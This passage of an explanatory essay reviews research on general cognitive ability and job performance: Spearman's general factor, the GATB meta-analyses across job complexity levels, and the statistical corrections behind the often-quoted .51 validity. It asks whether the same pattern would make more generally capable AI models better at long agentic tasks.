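# Human general intelligence as a predictor of complex job performance, and what it implies for AI agents

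## What is being compared, and how does the argument run?

Personnel psychology is the study of how employers choose workers and how well those choices turn out. Since the early twentieth century, its researchers have tested applicants and employees on vocabulary, arithmetic, reasoning and similar skills, and compared the scores with their job performance. People who score high across such tests tend to do better work, and the link appears strongest in complex jobs. Psychologists call what diverse mental tests measure in common *general cognitive ability*, though many papers write "general mental ability", "GMA" or simply "g".

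Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are also tested, and some score higher than others on nearly every test. Companies now use these models for jobs that would take a person hours or days. Some people therefore argue that if general ability predicts good work in humans, especially in complex jobs, then more generally capable AI models should also do better work, especially on long, open-ended tasks. Judging that argument requires some statistics from psychology and a few terms from AI research.

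### Spearman's observation and the general factor

The argument rests on a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman reported in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He compared preparatory school pupils' standing in Classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. For each pair of skills he calculated a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 means that one set predicts the other exactly. Every correlation was positive, from .40 between music and telling tones apart to .83 between Classics and French. Musical talent correlated more strongly with Classics (.63), and even with mathematics (.51), than with telling tones apart.

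Spearman's explanation was that each test draws partly on something common to all of them and partly on something specific to itself. If two tests correlate with the common element at *a* and *b* and share nothing else, they should correlate with each other at *a* × *b*. Tests at .9 and .7 would correlate at .63, and tests at .9 and .5 at .45. The more strongly a test correlates with the common element, the more strongly it should correlate with every other test. As predicted, every other skill in the school data correlated best with Classics, and the order of the rest hardly changed from one row of the correlation table to the next.

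Spearman also estimated that the common element accounted for 74 percent of skill in mathematics, 49 percent in music and 19 percent in judging small differences of weight. He made a large correction for measurement error to get these percentages. The same correction gave correlations of 1.01 and 1.04 between the common element in the pupils' intelligence and the common element in their sensory skills. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

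The positive correlations have held up very well. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews evidence from many test batteries and populations, in which a single dimension, the *general factor*, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores. Statisticians find this factor by calculating the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people.

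A general factor is a pattern in a table of correlations, and it may or may not correspond to anything inside a person. Krakauer calls the statistical regularity "psychometric g" and a single capacity that would cause it "psychological g". Spearman came to think of the cause as a kind of mental energy, although the 1904 paper allows for a "group of Functions". Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test samples many small mental processes, and that tests correlate positively just because their samples overlap. A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that separate abilities help one another grow as a person develops, so they become correlated without a common cause. The dispute hardly matters for predicting who will do a job well, but it matters a good deal for applying the result to a machine, which may have no counterpart to the human cause.

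The factor also describes differences between people, but "intelligence" can mean the capacity that lets humans, and not chimpanzees, work out how to launch a space probe. The entry *General intelligence*, on a wiki that the AI safety community maintains, treats that capacity and Spearman's factor as separate concepts. If all adults could recognise faces equally well, face recognition would still be an impressive ability, but it would contribute nothing to the general factor.

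### How to read a correlation

A correlation allows a forecast, and the rule is simple when both scores are in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. On the IQ scale it is 15 points, and a person one standard deviation above average outscores about 84 percent of people. If *r* is the correlation, then

predicted performance = *r* × test score,

with both quantities counted in standard deviations from the average. At *r* = .50, the best forecast for a person one standard deviation above average on the test is performance half a standard deviation above average. At *r* = .22 the forecast is about a fifth of a standard deviation. These two values lie close to the highest and lowest of the estimates for general cognitive ability and job performance that Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*,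 set side by side: .51 from 1998 and .23 from newer data.

Squaring the correlation gives the variance explained, which is the share of the spread in performance that goes with the spread in test scores. It is 25 percent at .50 and just under 5 percent at .22. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who scores one standard deviation above average has a 72 percent chance of outperforming the average worker when *r* is .50 and a 59 percent chance when *r* is .22, compared with 50 percent if the test predicted nothing. The squared figures can mislead an employer, because the expected gain from hiring higher scorers grows with *r* itself. A test at .50 explains about five times as much variance as a test at .22, but the expected gain from using it in hiring is only a little over twice as large.

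The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a study of how the US military could measure job performance, gives a hypothetical example in which test scores and job performance correlate at .40 among 400 people. Of the 100 people with low scores, 47 perform unacceptably, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. But 53 of the high scorers are only adequate, and 2 of the low scorers are superior. A correlation of that size is useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, but it doesn't reliably predict how any one of them will perform.

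### What the tests are meant to predict

In personnel psychology, a test's *validity* is its correlation with a measure of job performance, called the *criterion*. The criterion may be a supervisor's rating, a grade from a training course, or a hands-on test in which an observer scores the worker on real tasks. No criterion captures a whole job. The National Research Council points out that training grades depend largely on written tests, so they may reward verbal ability more than the job does and may ignore the handling of equipment. An aptitude test that relies heavily on verbal ability would then seem to predict job performance better than it does.

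*Criterion reliability* is how consistently the criterion measures performance, for example how closely two supervisors agree about one worker. When they disagree a lot, the noise in their ratings lowers the correlation with test scores. *Range restriction* means that test scores vary less among a firm's employees than among its applicants. If a firm rejects everyone with a low score, nobody sees how the low scorers would have performed, and the correlation among the remaining people is lower than it would be among all applicants. *Observed validity* is the correlation researchers find in their sample. *Operational validity* is their estimate of the correlation among applicants, after correcting for unreliable criteria and sometimes for range restriction. Much of the dispute over how well general cognitive ability predicts performance is about how much to correct.

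*Job complexity* is how much information processing a job demands, and researchers usually code it from official job descriptions. If a test's validity changes with job complexity, psychologists call complexity a *moderator*. Complexity is different from *job autonomy*, which is how far workers decide for themselves what to do and how. For example, a night watchman may have a lot of autonomy in a simple job.

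### General capability and AI agents

AI researchers compare models with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's *general capability* is its overall level across many of them. The research group Epoch AI merges 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by a method that modern IQ tests also use:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

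Here C<sub>m</sub> is the capability of model *m*, D<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α<sub>b</sub> measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. On a benchmark with α equal to 1, a model that scores 88 percent has a capability 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27 percent has a capability 1 unit below it, so their capabilities differ by 3 units. The fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the table of known scores, and a model gets a high capability value by doing well on hard benchmarks.

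The index's units are a convention. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an EA Forum essay, notes that Epoch AI first scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7 and later, after a change of scale, at 150. The essay argues that equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in ability, and that IQ points have the same defect. Both scales rank test-takers more reliably than they measure the distance between them.

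General capability in this sense differs from breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, treats generality as the range of contexts and tasks that an agent can handle, and grades it either by the minimum level a system reaches across tasks or by the number and variety of tasks it has mastered. A high index value shows that a model does well on the benchmarks in the index, but it is weaker evidence about kinds of work that no benchmark covers.

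An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal someone has given it, with little human direction. To fix a fault in a large program, an agent may read the files, change some code, run the tests, study the errors and try again. An *agentic task* is one that needs this sort of planning, action and correction. The model depends on a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicted success on coding benchmarks by adding one contribution for the model and one for the scaffold, and its forecasts for held-out pairings of the two were close to the best possible. Comparing two agents with different scaffolds therefore means comparing the scaffolds as well as the models.

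### The argument in four steps

In these terms the analogy runs as follows:

1. In people, general cognitive ability predicts job performance, most strongly in complex jobs.
2. AI models differ from one another along a comparable general dimension.
3. Agentic tasks resemble complex, autonomous jobs.
4. So success at agentic tasks should rise with a model's general capability, and most of all on the hardest tasks.

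Psychologists have studied the claim about people for decades. Schmidt and Hunter's *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) argues that general cognitive ability predicts performance within an occupation better than any other ability or trait, and better than experience. The claim that AI models differ along a general dimension of ability can be tested with the kind of analysis that Spearman began, using models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects. Ilić and Gignac (2024) did this in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reasoning explicitly from human intelligence, and found a general factor among 591 language models. Whether agentic tasks resemble complex jobs is harder to test, because the answer depends on a judgement about which features of work matter. Length, difficulty and freedom of method are separate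 properties, and a benchmark task can have one without the others.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The argument also assumes that whatever makes general ability useful to people in complex work operates in AI models too, and a correlation between test scores and job ratings cannot establish that. The conclusion predicts that more capable models will succeed more often at agentic tasks and, as the research on job complexity suggests, that their advantage will be larger on harder tasks. The first prediction could be true without the second if more capable models succeeded more often by the same margin on easy and hard tasks.

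Writers mostly make the analogy in passing, a step or two at a time. The EA Forum essay on the missing y-axis comes close to the first two steps. It calls IQ a "not-too-bad predictor" of outcomes that include job performance, and adds that AI models and their benchmarks "behave much the same way", but it does so to introduce a discussion of measurement scales. Ethan Mollick went further toward the conclusion in *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing in November 2025. He wrote that benchmarks taken together seem to measure some underlying ability, and that its growth shows up in real work from medicine to finance. He compared choosing a model to hiring, but added that no firm would pick a vice president on a college admission test alone, and that even the best models differ from one task to the next.

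Critics have sometimes stated the idea more clearly than the people who rely on it. *There is no IQ for AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who would deny that AI has an IQ still reason as if it had one, for instance when they draw a graph of progress with an axis that nobody could measure. That is a fair description of a habit. But commenters on the essay disputed its further claim that AI skills show no general factor, and Ilić and Gignac's result contradicts it. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, makes a narrower objection. It accepts that a single number suits a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-2 with the much stronger GPT-4, but doubts that one is useful once models differ in whether they have memory, vision or agency at all.

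In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to hiring, where employers look for what sets applicants apart and take for granted what nearly all adults share, such as the ability to perceive their surroundings and to communicate. Employers can't take these abilities for granted in AI models, which hold more factual knowledge than any person but can still fail at things that look elementary, such as acting reliably in a visually cluttered place. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman, writing for the OECD, notes that intelligence tests exist to predict an outcome and seldom directly measure the skills a given task needs. A human applicant's good score is thus evidence of many abilities the test didn't measure, because people who score well tend to have those abilities too. Researchers have to measure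 how far the same holds for AI models.

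## What did the classic meta-analyses find about ability and job complexity?

The claim that general cognitive ability predicts performance best in complex jobs depends heavily on studies that the US Employment Service ran with one test, the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). Psychologists have reanalysed these studies several times since 1980, and most of the figures they quote for high, medium and low job complexity come from these studies.

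### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The Employment Service helped unemployed people find work, and it used the battery to judge which jobs might suit them. The battery's twelve short tests yield nine aptitude scores. One of them, "general learning ability" or G, combines a vocabulary test, an arithmetic reasoning test and a test of three-dimensional shapes. Others cover verbal, numerical and spatial aptitude, and three measure coordination and dexterity. For each occupation it studied, the Service tested a group of workers or trainees, collected a measure of how well they did (usually supervisors' ratings) and published a technical report. The occupations ranged from bookkeeping machine operator to bomb-fuse assembler.

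A single study of this kind gave an imprecise estimate, because the average sample had only about 75 people. If the true correlation is .25, about 95% of samples that size will produce values between about .04 and .46. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) report in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* that until the late 1970s most psychologists thought these differences were real and that a test could work in one workplace and fail in another that looked the same. Schmidt and Hunter attributed most of the variation to small samples. They developed a form of *meta-analysis* that averages the observed validities, giving larger samples more weight, and then corrects the average for unreliable criteria and range restriction.

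The GATB data fit their explanation. *GATB Validities*, a chapter of a 1989 report by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, covers 755 studies. The observed validities for cognitive ability range from about −.2 to above .7, but in the 33 studies with more than 300 people, 85 percent of them fall between .11 and .30.

John Hunter pooled 515 of the studies, covering 38,620 people, for the US Department of Labor. About 80 percent of the studies dated from the 1950s and 1960s. The criterion was job proficiency in 425 of them and training success in the other 90. Hunter measured general cognitive ability by adding together the general, verbal and numerical scores. This measure's operational validity averaged .45 for job proficiency and .54 for training success. The results appeared in government reports and then in a journal article by Hunter and Hunter (1984), *Validity and utility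 of alternative predictors of job performance*, which found no other predictor equal to ability for entry-level jobs.

### How Hunter coded complexity

The Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* gave every job a numerical code. Three of its digits rated how the worker dealt with data, with people and with things, and a low digit meant more demanding work. Hunter's three levels used only the Data and Things digits:

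- High complexity: Data 0 or 1, or Things 0.
- Medium complexity: Data 2, 3 or 4.
- Low complexity: Data 5 or 6, or Things 6.

These levels merge five job families. The table describes each family's work and shows how many of its workers were in the job performance studies and how well the tests predicted their performance. The operational validities are the ones Schmidt and Hunter quote, and the other figures come from *GATB Validities*.

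| Job family | Complexity | Workers | Cognitive ability, operational validity | Cognitive ability, observed validity | Psychomotor ability, observed validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesising and coordinating information | High | 2,424 | .58 | .30 | .17 |
| Setting up machines, precision work | High | 1,142 | .56 | .31 | .20 |
| Analysing, compiling, computing | Medium | 12,705 | .51 | .27 | .21 |
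| Copying and comparing | Low | 13,367 | .40 | .20 | .27 |
| Feeding machines and unloading them | Low | 1,155 | .23 | .14 | .35 |

With the job families merged, Hunter's operational validities were .56 for high, .50 for medium and .39 for low complexity. The very low value for machine feeders hardly affects the last figure, since they make up less than a tenth of the workers at that level. The high level has only about 12 percent of all the workers, and a third of those set up machines, so "high complexity" here covers skilled machine work as well as professional and managerial jobs. The code also doesn't record how long a task lasts or how much freedom the worker has.

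As job complexity decreases, the observed validities fall less evenly than the operational ones. They are nearly the same for the three most complex job families, at .30, .31 and .27, and most of the drop comes in the less complex families.

### The reverse pattern for dexterity

The last column of the table shows the opposite trend for psychomotor ability, the sum of the scores for motor coordination, finger dexterity and manual dexterity. It predicted performance best among machine feeders (.35) and worst among people who synthesise and coordinate information (.17). Across the 515 studies, cognitive and psychomotor tests had the same average observed validity (.25), but they predicted performance well in different jobs.

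Studies of better-educated workers tended to find higher validities for cognitive ability (a correlation of .15 between years of schooling and validity) and lower ones for psychomotor ability (−.36). The committee attributed this to job complexity, since complex jobs require more schooling.

This matters for the analogy because it shows that performance in complex jobs is not simply easier to predict regardless of the test used. Which ability predicts performance seems to depend on what the job demands, and general cognitive ability has its advantage where the work consists of handling information. In 264 newer studies, however, the committee found lower validities for both kinds of ability, and the validities for cognitive ability followed a much less regular order across job families.

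### Where the .51 comes from

The best-known number in this literature is .51, which Schmidt and Hunter gave in 1998 as the operational validity of general cognitive ability. It is Hunter's value for medium-complexity jobs only. Schmidt and Hunter chose it because that level contained 62 percent of US jobs, including skilled manual work and the middle ranks of office work, and they wrote that their conclusions applied mainly to those jobs. Hunter's average for all jobs was lower, at .45, and his value for professionals was higher than .51.

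The same article gives a second reason why ability might matter more in complex jobs, and it does not depend on validity. Workers differ more in output when the work is complex. One standard deviation of output was 19 percent of the average in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, 32 percent in skilled jobs and 48 percent in managerial and professional jobs. The forecast from the previous section can be put in these units:

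extra output = *r* × (standard deviation of output) × test score.

For a person one standard deviation above average in ability, Hunter's validities imply about 8 percent more output than average in semi-skilled work (.40 × 19), 16 percent in skilled work (.51 × 32) and 28 percent in a profession (.58 × 48). If the validity were .40 in every job, the advantage would still be 19 percent in a profession, compared with 8 percent in semi-skilled work. So a large part of the economic payoff from ability in complex jobs would remain even if validity did not vary with job complexity. These figures assume that researchers can count the output of managers and professionals, which is harder than counting parts on an assembly line.

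Performance in training programmes is an exception to the complexity pattern. Schmidt and Hunter report an operational validity of .56 for it, which they describe as essentially equal at all job levels.

### Why the later figures are higher

Schmidt, Shaffer and Oh (2008), in *Increased Accuracy for Range Restriction Corrections*, applied a new correction to Hunter's results. Using the same data, they obtained operational validities of .68 for high-complexity jobs, .62 for medium and .50 for low, which were 21 to 28 percent higher than before.

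The change came from how they treated range restriction. Hunter had used a formula for *direct* restriction, which occurs when an employer hires people on the test score itself. Restriction is *indirect* when the employer hires on something correlated with the score, such as an interview or a school record. In most GATB samples, employers had chosen the workers by such other means. A test score reflects both ability and luck on the day, and an interviewer can select for ability but not for luck. Luck therefore varies as much among the people hired as among the applicants, so the spread of scores narrows less than the spread of ability. The direct formula uses only the spread of scores, so it corrects too little, as Le and Schmidt (2006) explain with the GATB as their example. Hunter, Schmidt and Le estimated that earlier meta-analyses had understated the correlation between general cognitive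 ability and job performance by about 25 percent. Researchers still dispute how large the correction should be.

The 2008 article also contains a higher set of figures: .78, .61 and .55 for high, medium and low complexity. *A Call for More Research on the Relationship Between Intelligence and Job Performance* (Oh, 2014) explains that these are averages over eight meta-analyses from North America and Europe, which overlap very little and which the 2008 article corrected by the indirect method. They differ from the GATB figures of .68, .62 and .50 because they draw on other tests, jobs and countries. In the GATB figures the largest step is between low and medium complexity, while in the pooled figures it is between medium and high. For the most complex jobs, the pooled estimate is .78 and Hunter's is .56, and the choice of data accounts for nearly as much of that gap as the choice of formula.

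*A meta-analytic study of general mental ability validity for different occupations* (Salgado and colleagues, 2003) sorted jobs in the European Community into the same three levels of complexity, and it too found that validity rises with complexity for both job performance and training. Its estimate of criterion reliability, .52 for supervisors' ratings, is lower than the .60 that Hunter had assumed, which makes the correction larger. In 2014, Oh could cite only one small meta-analysis from outside North America and Europe, which covered three South Korean samples and found an operational validity of .53.

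### Salgado and Moscoso's return to the technical reports

Hunter had assumed a value for the reliability of the criterion and had combined all measures of job performance. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, went back to the Employment Service's reports to improve on both points. They found 467 reports from 1950 to 1985 with 630 independent samples, about 100 more samples and 6,000 more people than Hunter had. Two coders assigned the complexity levels from the *Dictionary* codes, and their assignments correlated at .90.

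In 39 studies the reports recorded how closely supervisors agreed with each other, and the average was .70. Salgado and Moscoso suggest that agreement was so high because the Service collected the ratings purely for research, with its analysts on hand to help the supervisors. The correction divides the observed validity by the square root of this reliability, which raises it by 29 percent at .60 but by only 20 percent at .70. They also found less range restriction than Hunter had. The test scores of people in the job studies had on average 73 percent of the workforce's spread, compared with Hunter's 67 percent. Although they used the newer method for indirect restriction, their operational validities for job proficiency were lower than Hunter's originals, at .50 for high, .44 for medium and .32 for low complexity.

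The results below are operational validities of the battery's G score for each criterion, with the number of studies in brackets. The G score predicted nearly every criterion better than Hunter's sum of three scores did.

| Criterion | High complexity | Medium complexity | Low complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' ratings | .50 (45) | .44 (214) | .34 (178) |
| Work samples | no studies | .55 (9) | .40 (2) |
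| Production records | no studies | .37 (7) | .20 (24) |
| Instructors' ratings in training | .60 (2) | .53 (35) | .55 (8) |
| Grades in training | .62 (38) | .64 (33) | no studies |

A work sample is a hands-on test, such as repairing a series of faulty electric motors. Among medium-complexity jobs, the validity of general cognitive ability is .18 higher for work samples than for production records, which count what a worker produces on the job. That difference is as large as the one between high-complexity and low-complexity jobs. Salgado and Moscoso suggest that general cognitive ability may predict people's best performance better than their usual performance. The work-sample figures come from only 11 studies and about 700 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

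Validity rises with job complexity for all three measures of job performance, but hardly at all for the training measures. Instructors' ratings were slightly easier to predict in low-complexity jobs than in medium ones, and grades slightly easier in medium-complexity jobs than in high ones. When the two training measures are combined, the validities are .62, .58 and .55, a slope less than half as steep as the one for job proficiency. General cognitive ability seems to help people learn almost any job, and how much it helps seems to differ between jobs mainly after training.

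The evidence is weakest for high-complexity jobs. The figure of .50 is based on 3,003 of the 35,113 workers in the job performance studies, and the performance of those 3,003 was measured only by supervisors' ratings. Their observed validity was .28, against .27 for workers in medium-complexity jobs. Nearly all of the gap between .50 and the medium-complexity figure of .44 therefore comes from the correction for range restriction, which was larger for high-complexity jobs because the people in them had more similar test scores. The two studies of instructors' ratings for high-complexity jobs had 108 trainees in total. Salgado and Moscoso collected no reports that measured performance in these jobs with hands-on work tests or counts of output.

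## Why would general ability matter more in complex jobs?

Whether general ability should also matter more in complex jobs for AI models depends on why it does for people. If more able people do better in complex jobs because they learn those jobs faster, the pattern may not hold for a model that doesn't learn on the job. If they do better because they cope better with unfamiliar problems, the pattern may hold for models that also cope better with them. Psychologists have proposed both causes and tested parts of each, but it is mostly inference that either explains the difference between simple and complex jobs.

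### Learning the job

In John Hunter's explanation, ability matters mainly because it helps people acquire job knowledge. People with higher ability learn the facts, rules and procedures of a job faster, so they know more after the same time in the job. People who know more do the work better, and their supervisors notice.

Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986), in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, tested the chain on four studies with 1,474 people in total. They used path analysis, in which researchers decide which variables could cause which others and then calculate from the correlations how strong each causal path must be. The strength of an indirect route is the product of its paths, so if ability and experience are unrelated,

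correlation of ability with work sample = direct effect + (ability → knowledge) × (knowledge → work sample).

Schmidt and Hunter quote three correlations from this study: .48 between ability and job knowledge, .38 between ability and scores on a hands-on work sample, and zero between ability and length of experience. Because ability and experience were uncorrelated, the .48 can serve as a rough estimate of the first path, from ability to knowledge. If ability affected work sample scores only through knowledge, the second path, from knowledge to scores, would have to be .79, because .48 × .79 = .38. Schmidt and colleagues also found a small direct effect of ability, which makes the second path somewhat weaker, but job knowledge was still the strongest influence on scores. Experience, like ability, worked chiefly by adding to knowledge.

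The study also confirmed Hunter's earlier finding that job knowledge affected supervisors' ratings several times as much as hands-on performance did. Most of the validities for different levels of job complexity use such ratings to measure performance, so some of the link with ability may arise because supervisors reward what a worker visibly knows.

The chain also fits the demanding job of flying military aircraft. In *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents*, Ree, Carretta and Teachout followed 3,428 trainee pilots. Ability directly influenced how much the trainees learned about flying, and that knowledge in turn influenced their performance in the air.

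Path analysis can't show that the causes run in the assumed direction, and a written test of job knowledge may correlate with an ability test partly because both are written tests. Schmidt and Hunter's summary figures also suggest that job knowledge explains only part of ability's effect on performance. They give job knowledge tests an operational validity of .48 and a correlation of .48 with ability. If ability affected performance only through what knowledge tests measure, its validity should be about .48 × .48 = .23, well below their figure of .51. When they combine the two tests to predict performance, ability gets a weight of .36 and job knowledge .31, although full mediation would leave ability with almost none. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different sets of studies and a knowledge test misses some of what a worker knows, but it leaves room for ability to help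 in some other way.

Hunter's chain can explain why general ability matters more in complex jobs only if we also assume that those jobs contain more to learn. Even a slow learner may know everything about a machine feeder's job within weeks, while an engineer has new things to learn for decades. The flat results for training are consistent with this if jobs differ mainly in how long the learning goes on. But the path studies did not compare jobs at different levels of complexity. An AI model gets most of its knowledge before it starts any task, so the chain could apply to it only in a modified form.

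### Coping with complexity itself

Another explanation does not depend on learning. In *Why g matters* (1997), the sociologist Linda Gottfredson argues that general cognitive ability is essentially the ability to deal with complex information. A task is complex in this sense if it is new to the person, involves ambiguous or incomplete information, or requires weighing many things at once. Two workers with the same knowledge but different general ability would then still perform differently, and the gap between them would widen as the task became more complex.

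Gottfredson treats jobs and daily tasks much as Spearman treated school subjects. *g, Jobs, and Life* compares the things people have to do in life to the subtests of an intelligence test, some of which depend on general ability more than others. Spearman's multiplication rule shows what follows. If an ability test correlates with the general factor at .9 and performance in a complex job correlates with it at .6, test and job should correlate at .54. For a simple job at .25, the figure would be about .23. (The job values here are made up for illustration.)

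The evidence that complexity makes general ability matter more is strongest for mental tests, where items that require more mental manipulation tend to correlate better with the general factor. For everyday life, Gottfredson uses the National Adult Literacy Survey, which gave American adults tasks such as reading a transport schedule, filling in a form or interpreting a news article. People with higher ability were more likely to succeed, and Gottfredson argues that even small advantages add up over a lifetime. For jobs, the main evidence is that ability tests predict performance better in more complex work, but this is also the finding the theory is supposed to explain. A direct test would hold job knowledge constant and vary only the complexity of the work.

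Such a test would be hard to run on real jobs, because complex jobs also differ from simple ones in other ways. *Overall Job Complexity* (2018), a blog post, reproduces Gottfredson's description of a factor found by analysing the demands of many occupations. Jobs high on this factor require workers to combine and analyse information, but they also involve "much responsibility, little supervision, and considerable psychological stress". Ability might matter more in these jobs because the information is complex, because nobody is there to correct mistakes, or both. A second problem is that workers of very different ability seldom do the same job, since people often choose or are given tasks according to what they can handle, as *g, Jobs, and Life* notes. AI researchers can avoid this second problem by giving every model the same task.

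*General mental ability in the world of work* presents evidence that a set of specific aptitudes, weighted to suit each job, predicts performance no better than general ability alone. This is evidence against the rival explanation that complex jobs need particular talents, such as spatial ability for an engineer, and that general tests pick these up indirectly.

### Practice, and tasks that keep changing

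Phillip Ackerman studied in the laboratory how the influence of ability changes as people practise. *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities* (Ackerman, 1989) divides skill learning into three phases and identifies the kind of ability that limits performance in each. Beginners have to work out what to do, which takes attention and draws on general ability. With practice the steps join into a routine, and performance depends more on *perceptual speed*, which is how quickly someone can encode and compare simple symbols. Eventually the routine becomes automatic, and the remaining differences in performance come mostly from how fast people move.

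This progression requires a *consistent* task, where the same signal always calls for the same response. If the right response keeps changing, nobody can make it automatic, so general ability should keep mattering however long the person practises. Complexity also makes general ability matter more at the start. In many real tasks, the consistent parts can become automatic while the rest still needs attention.

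In one experiment, 100 students saw abbreviations such as "MM", for the middle key of the middle row, and pressed the matching number key. Over 810 trials, their average response time fell from 1.25 to 0.73 seconds. Speed was moderately correlated with general ability at first, but with practice that correlation fell and the correlation between speed and simple reaction time rose.

A harder experiment simulated air traffic control. Sixty-five students admitted planes from a queue, moved them through a holding pattern and landed them before they ran out of fuel. Two of the six rules for moving and landing planes determined which runways each plane could use in the current weather, and the weather changed about twice a minute. Over three hours of practice, the average time to respond to a change in the wind fell from 16.2 to 5.1 seconds, and the standard deviation between students fell from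 9.2 to 2.1 seconds. The correlation with reasoning ability declined in this experiment too.

Ackerman describes the shrinking spread as people becoming more alike, which is true when the spread is measured in seconds. Relative to the average time, it shrank much less, from 57 to 41 percent, so most of the convergence came from everyone getting faster.

The psychologist David Hambrick (1998) reviewed the published version of these experiments, Ackerman (1988), and found uneven support for the theory. The influence of general ability declined with practice in six of the eight experiments, but the decline was not statistically significant in the air traffic task, the most complex of them. When Ackerman made a task inconsistent, its correlation with general ability started higher but fell about as fast as in the consistent version. This counts against the theory's most important claim for complex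 jobs, that ability keeps its influence when the task keeps changing.

Ackerman's theory is also limited to skills that depend on movement, such as driving or operating simple machinery. The report explicitly excludes chess mastery and solving physics problems, so applying the theory to managers or lawyers is an extrapolation. *Ability determinants of complex skill acquisition* found the opposite trend even in the laboratory. People learned a complex task alone or in pairs, and the link between cognitive ability and performance grew stronger over the training sessions in both groups.

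The distinction between consistent and changing work is still useful for the comparison with AI. Repairing a different program each time is closer to Ackerman's inconsistent task than to a practised routine. Under the theory, general ability should continue to influence how well an agent does such work.

### Does the advantage fade on the job?

If ability matters mainly to beginners, it should predict performance less well as workers gain experience. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024), in *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, tested this with 10,088 people in 31 US military occupations. The data came from the military's job performance measurement project, which the National Research Council had examined in its 1991 study. They measured ability by a combined mathematics and verbal score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, and experience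 by time in service.

The test for fading is an *interaction*, which can be written as the last term of an equation:

performance = *a* + *b* × ability + *c* × experience + *d* × (ability × experience).

A negative *d* would mean that the advantage of ability shrinks with each additional year of service, and a positive *d* that it grows. Across the 31 occupations, the average interaction was close to zero, so someone with a higher test score had about the same lead over a colleague whether both had served for a short time or a long one.

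Experience still matters. Riot IQ's *The validity of general cognitive ability predicting job-specific performance is stable*, a short summary by a company that sells an intelligence test, reports that in many Navy and Air Force jobs time in service predicted performance better than the ability score did. The advantages of ability and experience add together.

The steady lead is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Ackerman's theory, in which practice gradually removes the advantage, but military work may involve enough changing tasks to keep ability relevant. It also complicates Hunter's chain, because if ability only sped up learning on the job, the lead should start small and grow, at least for a while. This suggests that either most of the gap opens during training, before the job begins, or ability also improves performance directly. The time in service studied covers a narrower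 range of experience than a full career, so the study provides little evidence about performance after twenty years in a profession.

### Larger differences in output

Ability also matters more in complex jobs because workers in them differ more in output, as the figures from Schmidt and Hunter showed. The same correlation between ability and performance therefore corresponds to a larger difference in output.

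A correlation between test scores and output doesn't measure how much workers' output differs. Suppose three workers with low, average and high test scores make 90, 100 and 110 parts a day, and three workers with the same scores in another factory make 60, 100 and 140. The correlation is 1 in both factories, but hiring the best scorer instead of the average one adds 10 parts a day in the first and 40 in the second. The gain also depends on how selective the employer can be. An employer who has to hire every applicant gains nothing from a test, and neither does one whose workers would all produce the same amount.

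Studies that measured or counted what workers produced found larger differences in output between workers in complex jobs, but the reason is less clear. Ackerman's work suggests that long practice at a consistent task may bring workers' performance closer together, while work that keeps changing leaves it further apart. An assembly line would also narrow the differences, because it sets the same pace for everyone. Similarly, a more capable AI model could be worth much more on difficult work than on easy work, even if general capability predicted success equally well on both.

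## How much of the reported correlation comes from statistical corrections?

The best-known estimate of the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance is .51. The observed correlation was .28. Correcting for unreliable performance ratings added .08, and correcting for range restriction added another .15. Most psychologists accept the correction for unreliable ratings, but since 2022 they have argued about the one for range restriction, and some now put the correlation at .31 or even .22.

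### From .28 to .51

The .28 is the average observed validity in Hunter's studies of medium-complexity jobs. Hunter assumed a reliability of .60 for supervisors' ratings. One supervisor's rating then correlates at √.60, or .775, with the average rating that a large number of supervisors would give. The test's correlation with a single rating is too low in the same proportion, so the correction divides by that number:

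.28 / √.60 = .36

The correction for range restriction needs a ratio, *U*, which is the standard deviation of test scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the workers in the study. Hunter put it at 1.5. The formula for direct range restriction is

corrected *r* = *U* × *r* / √(1 + (*U*² − 1) × *r*²)

With *r* at .36 and *U* at 1.5, the numerator is .54 and the denominator is 1.08, which gives .50. Hunter's .51 differs only by rounding. The first correction raises the variance explained from 8 percent to 13 percent, and the second raises it to about 26 percent, so half of the variance that .51 implies depends on *U* being 1.5.

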